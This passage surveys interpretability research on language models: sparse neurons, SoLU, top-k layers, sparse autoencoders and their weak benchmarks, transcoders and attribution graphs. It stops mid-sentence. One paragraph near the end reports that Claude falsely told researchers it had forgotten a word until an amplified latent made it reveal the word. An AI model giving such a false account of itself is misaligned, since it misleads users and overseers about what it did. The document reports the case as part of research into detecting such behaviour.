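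Larger models generally tolerated having more of their neuron outputs set to zero. LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked text over many steps, tolerated zeroing 68% of them on average, ranging from 51% to 83% depending on the task.

An L1 penalty can make neurons fire much more rarely. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* describes a ReLU model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer. The recommended penalty cut the number of neurons active on an average token from 911 per layer (16%) to 29 (0.5%). Average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%, and the model processed text 18% faster.

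More than 30% of the neurons in the penalised model were dead, meaning they didn't fire once in a training step of about a million tokens. The live neurons are therefore less selective than the average over all neurons suggests. If 30% are dead, the 29 neurons active per token come from about 3,900 live ones, so a live neuron fires on 0.74% of tokens on average. Dead neurons seem to be avoidable, since nudging their weights back towards random values after each training step revived nearly all of them and still left 29 active per token.

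The number of active neurons also depends on the token. Pieces of web addresses such as "doi" and "gov" activated the fewest, and words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most.

Both studies are about speed and accuracy. Neither examines what a single neuron responds to, or whether removing it would harm one behaviour and spare others. A low firing rate doesn't show that a neuron stands for one thing. A neuron that fires on 0.5% of tokens fires 5,000 times in a million tokens, which could be 5,000 mentions of chemistry or 1,000 mentions each of five unrelated subjects.

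### How features hid in small activations

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to change what neurons represent by changing the activation function. They expected the new function, SoLU, to favour features represented by a single neuron, because it passes on one large activation almost unchanged but shrinks the activations of a feature spread over many neurons.

Neurons became easier to interpret, but the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after the SoLU made them perform like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, at sizes up to 50 billion parameters. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation.

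To measure interpretability, some of the researchers looked at about 20 passages on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They marked the neuron interpretable if, within a minute or two, they could find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

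However, the normalisation step also undid much of what SoLU had done. Suppose a layer has four neurons. One feature puts 4 on the third neuron, and another puts 1 on each of the first two. Leaving out the learned rescaling that normally follows, the numbers are:

| Features present | Input $u$ | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | (0, 0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 3.79, 0) | (−0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58) |
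| Spread out | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Both | (1, 1, 4, 0) | (0.04, 0.04, 3.58, 0) | (−0.57, −0.57, 1.73, −0.60) |

After the SoLU, the spread-out feature's activations are about a tenth as large as the concentrated feature's. But when the spread-out feature is alone, normalisation divides by a much smaller number, so the two vectors end up exactly the same length and later layers can still read the feature. They can't do so only when the concentrated feature is also present, because the gap between the first and last neurons then shrinks from 2 to 0.03.

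In fact, the softmax denominator has no effect on the model's output. It scales the whole layer by one number, which normalisation cancels, so

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(u))=\mathrm{LN}(u\,e^{u}).$$

The exponential still gives large inputs more weight. But the competition that makes a feature spread across many neurons look tiny exists only in the activations the researchers were inspecting.

This is the clearest case of complexity being hidden from the researchers' view. The neurons looked simpler because the researchers looked at strong activations before normalisation, while the remaining features were in weak activations that normalisation made strong again. Elhage and colleagues checked this informally on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand, and after normalisation, the weaker activations were much more likely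 to be unrelated to those words. The check wasn't blinded and covered only one neuron, but the loss of performance without normalisation supports the same explanation.

Elhage and colleagues still thought SoLU was worthwhile, since it let them make sense of neurons in early layers that they couldn't understand before. They later became more pessimistic about their measure, which relied on strong activations. These show whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly, but further experiments suggested that this is a poor guide to its weaker activity, especially once researchers optimise for the measure.

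### A hard limit of eight neurons

Top-k selection closes this particular loophole, because a zero stays zero however much a later step multiplies it. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used it to build a small language model whose neurons could serve as known answers for testing other interpretability methods. Each feed-forward block computes

$$V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)).$$

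Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of a five-layer model with a 256-channel residual stream on simple children's stories. Each layer has $256M$ neurons, of which at most $K$ can fire on each token. They varied $M$ from 1 to 64, and set $K$ either between 8 and 64 or to unlimited. Their main model has $M=32$ and $K=8$, so at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer, or about 0.1%, fire on a token. They periodically reset neurons that had almost stopped firing, and 3.5% were dead at the end of training. With twice the width, 22.9% were dead.

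Across the 35 models, the loss roughly followed

$$\text{loss}=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}.$$

By this formula, lowering $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. Removing the limit reduces the number of neurons needed even further. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer matched the loss of the main sparse model, which has 8,192 per layer. The sparse model also has to compute the inputs of all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight, so it can skip only the second half of the block's work.

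A limit elsewhere in the network hurt performance much more. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied top-k to the outputs of whole layers instead of the feed-forward neurons, keeping 64 of up to 2,048 values in all but the last two layers. In their largest model, trained on ordinary web text, the loss rose from 2.23 to 2.45. Accuracy on the easy ARC science questions fell from 64% to 33%, not far above guessing, though they describe the effect on tasks as small.

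The sparse values responded to tokens more selectively. Each one's activity was typically as concentrated as if spread evenly over 400 to 1,100 of the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens, compared with more than 10,000 in the early layers of an ordinary model. Even so, a sparse value may not stand for one thing, because a few hundred tokens can have nothing in common.

### What an automated score measures

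Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of four models to test whether the neurons had clear meanings. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read the passages that activated each neuron most strongly and wrote a description of the neuron. It then used only this description to sort 20 new passages into ten where the neuron fired and ten where it did not. The score is the share of passages it sorted correctly.

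| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.5 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, at most 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The dense models also use ReLU, so some of their neurons output zero on any given token. The comparison is thus between a strict limit on firing and the sparsity that arises naturally. Extra width alone raised the score by 0.06, and the limit raised it by another 0.20, well beyond the margin of error of about 0.05.

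This is good evidence that the limit makes neurons easier to label, but weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning, because the test samples active passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires with strength 10 on ten words about sadness and 0.5 on 90 unrelated words. The words about sadness make up 10% of its firings but 69% of its total activation, so they would account for about 69% of the active test passages. If the description is "words about sadness" and the sorting is otherwise perfect, the neuron scores 0.84, almost as high as the average for the sparse model.

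The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons at several levels of activation and found a recognisable concept for each. One fires on "loud noise" and "loud bang", and another on "learned a lesson". Weak activations are sometimes harder to explain. A neuron in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, as in "they saw something beautiful – a rainbow". At a tenth of that strength, it also fires on "that" in "One day she heard that" and on "It" in a sentence about throwing a telephone away.

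The passages on which the neuron doesn't fire may also make the test easier. If a neuron fires only on mentions of loud sounds, the description "sounds" is too broad, but few random passages mention quiet sounds, so the test would rarely reveal the mistake. A fairer test would include near misses, such as passages about quiet sounds.

A score based on when a neuron fires also leaves out what keeps it silent. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied a neuron for speech verbs whose input averages −2 and drops to around −7 on "is" and "are". GELU maps both values to almost zero, so the neuron's output barely shows this suppression. The score doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the model's predictions either. Measuring that requires changing the neuron and observing the result.

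### Circuits of about twelve neurons

Korznikov and colleagues ran such tests on single prompts. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability, then added them to a circuit until it could nearly reproduce the prediction with all other neurons set to zero. Eleven neurons kept 95% of the original probability. Some detect the words "for", "something" and "to", others respond to hunger or to a named character, and the rest promote verbs, including "eat".

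They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. Of the 16 circuits, 15 reached 95% with at most 50 neurons, and the median size was 12. The circuits include only neurons, since all the attention heads keep running.

The circuits were often sufficient for a prediction but not fully necessary. Deleting the 11 neurons for "eat" cut its probability to a fifth. For a prompt ending in "looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but deleting them left 90% of the original probability, so other neurons could also produce the prediction. Deleting 11 random neurons had almost no effect on "eat", but this is a weak control. At most 40 of the model's 40,960 neurons fire on each token, so a random set of 11 would usually contain none that fired anywhere in the prompt. A better control would delete random neurons chosen from the active ones.

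Setting everything outside a circuit to zero can also cause the problem Drori found in weight-sparse networks, where normalisation amplifies the remaining signal because the residual stream is smaller. This might explain why the 20-neuron circuit for "chase" gave the word a probability 11% higher than the full model did. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to the deletion of neurons that had been lowering the word's probability, which is also possible. In another test, they set the hunger neuron to minus five times its usual activation, and "eat" became much less likely. But ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the model would never reach this state on its own.

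Each circuit explains one prompt, so these results don't show whether the same neurons recur across a task or matter only for that task. No dense model was tested the same way, and small neuron circuits may not require a top-k limit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in an ordinary model.

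### Squeezing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

In a further experiment, Korznikov and colleagues showed how neurons with one meaning can turn into neurons with many. They trained a dense layer to copy the outputs of their sparse model's third layer, using an eighth as many neurons. The copy was fairly accurate, with an error of 7.8% of the variance.

They then measured which dense neurons were active when each sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity linked to a typical sparse neuron. Conversely, 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity was linked to about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own"; verbs after "they"; "again" or "in" after "together"; and expressions of time after "upon". The sparse neurons linked to it handled these separately.

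The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, as superposition predicts. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control. However, the dense layer learned only to copy another layer, not to predict text.

The sparse layer is easier to interpret because each neuron represents fewer features, but it has eight times as many neurons to label. The limit also leaves the residual stream dense. All 8,192 neurons in a layer write to the same 256 channels, so their output directions have to overlap, and reading the stream directly still gives a mixture of features.

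## What do sparse dictionaries recover from a dense network?

Sparse dictionaries recover many directions that respond to recognisable concepts and change a network's behaviour when researchers amplify them. It is much less clear that these are the features the network uses, because dictionaries with partly random components score almost as well on several standard tests.

A dictionary tries to separate the mixture of features in the residual stream after training, without changing the network at all.

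### One vector through a small dictionary

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations $h$ into a list of latents $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Eh+b),\qquad \hat h=Dz+c .$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are learned constants, and each column $d_i$ of $D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent. In the standard version, training minimises

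$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\lVert d_i\rVert .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty like the one for neurons. The penalty includes the length of each column so that an SAE can't lower it by shrinking every latent and lengthening its column to compensate. Other versions replace the penalty with top-k selection.

The three arrows from the first section make a small dictionary, with one latent each for Hebrew text, chess notation and DNA sequences. Suppose the encoder uses the decoder's arrows and subtracts 0.1 from each reading, and that a Hebrew token produces the activations $h=(0.9,\,0.1)$.

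| Latent | Dot product with $h$ | After subtracting 0.1 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chess | −0.36 | −0.46 | 0 |
| DNA | −0.54 | −0.64 | 0 |

The decoder multiplies the Hebrew arrow by 0.8 and gets (0.8, 0), which misses the true activations by (0.1, 0.1). With $\lambda=0.2$, the loss is 0.02 for the error plus 0.16 for the penalty, or 0.18. Using about 0.96 of Hebrew and 0.11 of chess would reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the loss would be 0.21. So the loss favors a slightly wrong description that uses fewer features. It also favors 0.8 of Hebrew over 0.9, even though 0.9 would fit better, a bias known as shrinkage.

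Meanwhile, the network still passes (0.9, 0.1) to its next layer, and both numbers are nonzero. Only the description "0.8 of Hebrew" is sparse.

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known positive results come from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and on average, fewer than 300 were active per token. Many latents in the larger dictionaries never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. These dead latents made up 65% of the largest dictionary, leaving about 12 million live ones.

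One latent fires on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

Another latent responds to errors in code. It fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers raised the latent's activation on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have had without the mistake.

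These latents generally differ from the network's individual neurons. For 82% of the latents that Templeton and colleagues checked in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Randomly chosen latents were also easier to describe than randomly chosen neurons.

Holding a latent at ten times its maximum puts the network in a state it would never reach on its own, so this only shows that the direction can influence the output. Tests at normal strength are more informative. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt that says John wants to be alone and asks it to complete "John feels". When they set latents to zero, two had the largest effects on the choice between "sad" and "happy". One responds to people who want to be alone and the other to sadness.

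When a latent fires strongly, its concept is nearly always present. There is weaker evidence that a latent fires every time its concept appears. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, and later work found many cases where the concept appears but the latent doesn't fire.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The simplest way for a dictionary to miss complexity is to leave it in the reconstruction error. The three dictionaries explain at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, so up to 35% is missing from the description. Researchers who test latents often add the error back so that the network keeps working, as Li and Subramani did. The network can then still use information that no latent represents.

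Sparse dictionaries miss some rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets a latent depends largely on how often it appears in the training text. They estimate that a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They think extracting every feature with current methods would take far more computation than training the model did.

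Some latents are hardly sparse, firing on more than 10%, and sometimes more than 50%, of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these latents reflect real properties of the network, such as a record of each token's position. If so, some of what the network represents doesn't suit a sparse description.

### Latents that split

A bigger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error, but it also splits latents into several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. The 1-million dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary has two, and the 34-million dictionary has eleven. Specifying which 300 latents are active takes nearly 4,000 bits per token with the smallest dictionary and about 5,000 with the largest, which has 12 million live latents.

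Splitting can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l, which are easy to use together. Splitting is more of a problem when the dictionary no longer has a latent for the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. If the network treats all punctuation alike, none of the three matches the feature the network uses.

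A latent can also combine several simpler features, even if its label is short and accurate. In an experiment that Chanin and colleagues cite, researchers trained a second dictionary on the directions of a first one. It split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

### Latents with holes

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. Chanin and colleagues first produced it with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one feature occur only when a broader one was also present, just as the word "short" always comes with the property "starts with S". The broad latent stopped firing whenever the narrow feature was present, and the narrow latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions.

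The sparsity penalty favors a single combined latent when two features occur together. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. The sum of the two features has length 1.41, so one latent pointing in that combined direction adds only 1.41 and rebuilds the activations just as well. A top-k rule similarly favors the combined latent, because it uses one of the $k$ places instead of two.

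The same thing happens in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. One latent looks like a detector for tokens that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fires on all such tokens and no others. But it does not fire on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of that word, carries the information about the first letter. Setting this latent to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that represents "starts with S".

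Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption can make the tests of localisation described earlier misleading. Someone who deletes the "starts with S" latent may conclude that the model doesn't need first-letter information to spell "short", when that information is in another latent they didn't check.

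### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't compare a dictionary with them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. On average, 20 features were present at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20).

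When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on every input, recovered 43%.

Nearly all the recovered features were common, so the result is less bad than it sounds. With the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The dictionaries therefore captured much of what was usually present, though they would be a poor way to look for rare features.

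An easier version of the test, in which every feature was equally common, produced a more damaging result. The top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible. But an SAE that sets its sparsity limit for a whole batch of inputs recovered only 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right features.

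### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three baselines. If a standard test measures whether an SAE has learned real features, a dictionary with random parts should do much worse on it.

- The frozen decoder gives each latent a random direction that training can't change. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
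- The frozen encoder fixes at random what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only how strong the response must be and what the decoder does with it.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The interpretability test works like the one for neurons in the previous section. The best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. In the probing test, a simple classifier has to identify a property, such as a text's topic, from the single most useful latent. The baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. The causal editing test swaps latent values between tokens such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

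These headline scores don't all come from the same baseline, however:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing but does much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder does well on editing, but it isn't very random. Each of its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 channels typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this limit leaves a lot of room to learn. A limit of 0.95 allows a cosine of only 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, and it reduced the editing score to 0.68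 and the probing score to 0.64.

The trained SAEs also beat the baselines more often than the headline suggests. Across two models and several layers, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The experiment shows that absolute scores mean little. Even with the encoder frozen at random values, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. In probing tests, a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will probably contain one that correlates with any given topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, and suggest that researchers report the same baselines for every new type of SAE.

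### Random networks and noisy tests

A related check randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but differed more clearly in the small ones. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

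The control suggests that the high scores come from information about individual words, which even random networks pass on. An SAE can turn this information into latents for single words, and these are very easy to label. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but not in random models. So SAEs do pick up something learned in training, but the average interpretability score mostly fails to measure it.

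*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the tests in *SAEBench* (2025), the standard collection for comparing SAEs, and found that two of them performed badly. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a biased classifier, for example on data where all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers delete the latents for gender. On artificial data with known features, this test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether deleting the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category. When it deleted 500 latents at a time, its scores fell as training went on, so it favored less-trained SAEs.

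The remaining tests can often distinguish very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each and calculated 34 scores. Only seven scores separated the variants reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

Chanin also gives the smallest trustworthy difference between two single runs of a test, estimated for another SAE on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. This threshold is 0.016 for interpretability, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real. It is 0.035 for probing with one latent, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 could be noise.

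Chanin cites a finding that two SAEs trained with different random seeds, but otherwise identically, share about 30% of their latents. If the latents were simply the network's features, one would expect much more agreement.

### Simple probes do as well

If dictionaries find the concepts a network uses, they should help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this with probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a text from a network's activations. They collected 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or identifying an athlete's sport. For each task, they trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and other probes on up to 128 selected latents.

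One study tested whether adding SAE probes helps a researcher who already has five standard methods. For each task, the researcher picks the method that does best on a validation set and then applies it to new data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

SAEs gave no average improvement with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes or with wrong labels in the training data, even though a ready-made list of concepts might be expected to help more when data are poor, because it leaves less to learn. They often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, partly because some of the chosen latents had little to do with the task. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent improved the results.

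Results for steering are mixed. Templeton and colleagues looked for directions in Claude by subtracting the activations for a few negative examples from those for a few positive ones. In most of their case studies, these directions failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where a latent succeeded, but their comparison covered only a handful of cases. Chanin cites a larger benchmark in which steering with latents did worse than both prompting the model and steering with a difference between average activations.

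Tests by Kantamneni and colleagues show that a list of interpretable SAE latents isn't necessarily a better guide to a network than its raw activations. The researchers don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other things.

### What the defenders say

Defenders reply that these comparisons test the wrong use. *Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse at acting on known concepts, but argues that they are very good at discovering unknown ones. To build a probe for gender bias, researchers must first suspect gender bias and collect examples, whereas a dictionary gives them a list of concepts that may include something nobody suspected.

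In one example, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely claimed that it had. The latents active just before the answer unexpectedly included one for inner conflict. When the researchers amplified this latent, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget it.

Many of the faults described above matter less for this purpose. A researcher can still notice a concept through a latent that misses a fifth of the relevant cases, then train a probe to detect the concept more reliably. But if a dictionary has no latent for two boroughs out of five, its lack of a latent for deception is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

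Another defence is that latents are less unstable than they seem. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of a few features from a fixed list. They prove that if the features occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that is still exact must use at least twice as many entries for some activation vectors. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. One word for "tree beside a sidewalk" saves space, but describing a tree in a field then takes two words, one for the combination and one for "without the sidewalk". If the scenes vary enough, separate words for trees and sidewalks work better.

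The theory predicts that a small dictionary with suitable sparsity recovers the most common features, and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data and the missing London boroughs. The theory also predicts that a broad latent that splits as the dictionary grows should reappear once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the broad concept and its parts.

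Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity. For geography, species and word prefixes, both broad and narrow concepts were easiest to find in the two largest dictionaries, though some broad concepts disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones.

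These tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search, so the results may not apply to the inner layers of a chatbot. Stable latents are also not necessarily features the network uses. Language contains many sparse, recurring patterns, and Heap's random transformers show that a network can pass some of these on without having learned them. To find which latents the network uses, researchers have to trace their effects through later layers, as transcoders and attribution graphs are designed to do.

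## Can sparse dictionaries show how one feature causes another?

Researchers can use sparse dictionaries to hypothesize how one feature causes another on a single prompt, and experiments that intervene on the network support some of these hypotheses. Connections that hold across prompts are much harder to find, and the most popular method can omit steps that the network takes.

An SAE before a feed-forward block and another after it each give a short list of active latents, but the lists don't show which input latents produced which output latents. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that a latent's direction usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own activation function. Every input latent can therefore affect every output latent a little. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Farnik, Lawson and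 colleagues compare this to a Python function with 32,000 arguments, which nobody could follow even if every argument had a clear name.

The connections also change with the prompt. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(a + b − 1) from two latents, a and b. Raising a from 0 to 1 has no effect when b is 0, but raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1 when b is 1. So no single number describes how strongly a affects the neuron.

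### Circuits of latents and errors

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, left the network unchanged and estimated effects on its output. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70m, and wrote each activation vector as a sum of latents plus the reconstruction error. This sum equals the original vector exactly, so the network's computation doesn't change, and both latents and errors can serve as nodes in the circuit.

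One task was to choose the verb that agrees with the subject. To score a node on "The teacher", Marks and colleagues estimated how its value on "The teachers" would change $m$, the gap between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is":

$$\text{effect}\approx\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{teachers}}-a_{\text{teacher}}).$$

If a latent for plural nouns rises from 0 to 3 and the slope is 0.5, its effect is 1.5. For better accuracy, they averaged the slope at ten points between the two values. An edge's score is similarly the product of how far the earlier latent moves the later one and how much the later one affects the output. They averaged the scores over a task's sentences and kept the nodes and edges above a threshold.

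Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. However, those nodes include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. The circuit that Marks and colleagues explained by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and accounted for only 21% of performance.

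Marks and colleagues got more encouraging results in a practical test. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but only on male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. Its circuit had 67 latents, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. Deleting those 55 raised accuracy at identifying the profession on balanced data from 62% to 88% and lowered the classifier's agreement with gender from 87% to 54%, close to chance. The latents were selective enough to remove the gender signal while keeping the profession signal.

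### Replacing the feed-forward block

A slope only approximates an effect that passes through a feed-forward block. A transcoder avoids this approximation by replacing the block with a wider one whose activations are sparse. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders to predict the original block's output from its input. Each latent reads from the residual stream through an encoder vector and writes back through a decoder vector. If attention and normalisation stay fixed, the path from one latent's output to a later latent's input is linear.

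Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents write to the feed-forward output of their own layer and of every later layer. The CLT rebuilds the output of layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell} D^{\ell'\to\ell} z^{\ell'},$$

where $z^{\ell'}$ holds the latents of layer $\ell'$, and $D^{\ell'\to\ell}$ the directions they write to layer $\ell$. Training minimises the error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

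A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is meant to avoid listing the same concept once per layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path with seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the CLT replaced with latents in layer 1. The average path from prompt to answer was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

### One edge, worked out

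Ameisen and colleagues use the CLT to draw an attribution graph, which shows how the tokens of one prompt lead to one predicted token. They run the original network on the prompt and save its attention patterns and the numbers its normalisation layers divide by. They swap in the CLT, hold the saved values fixed, and add back the CLT's error at each layer and token as a constant. The weight of an edge is the source latent's activation times the dot product of the vector it writes and the vector the target reads.

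For example, latent A in layer 1 has an activation of 2. It writes in the direction (1, 0, 0) in layer 1 and (0.5, 0.5, 0) in layer 2, which add up to (1.5, 0.5, 0). Latent B, in layer 3 on the same token, has the encoder vector (1, −1, 2). Leaving out the scaling by normalisation, B's inputs are:

| Source | Direction written | Dot product with B's encoder | Activation | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
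| Latent A | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Token embedding | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error | (0.2, 0, −0.4) | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The edges add up to 2.4, which is exactly B's input before its activation function. If A were on an earlier token, its output could reach B only through attention. If an attention head put 80% of its attention on A's token and copied the vector unchanged, the edge would be 1.6.

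Ignoring signs, the error supplies 0.6 out of 3.6, or 17%, of B's input. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that does not come from errors, averaged over the graph's nodes, with more weight on influential ones. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only paths from prompt to answer that avoid errors. If errors supply 10% of every node's input, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score for paths of four steps is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

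### From millions of edges to an explanation

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest CLTs used an average of 88 and 235 latents per token, with reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%. Even so, the graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer. Here is the result for one prompt, with pruned nodes counted as errors:

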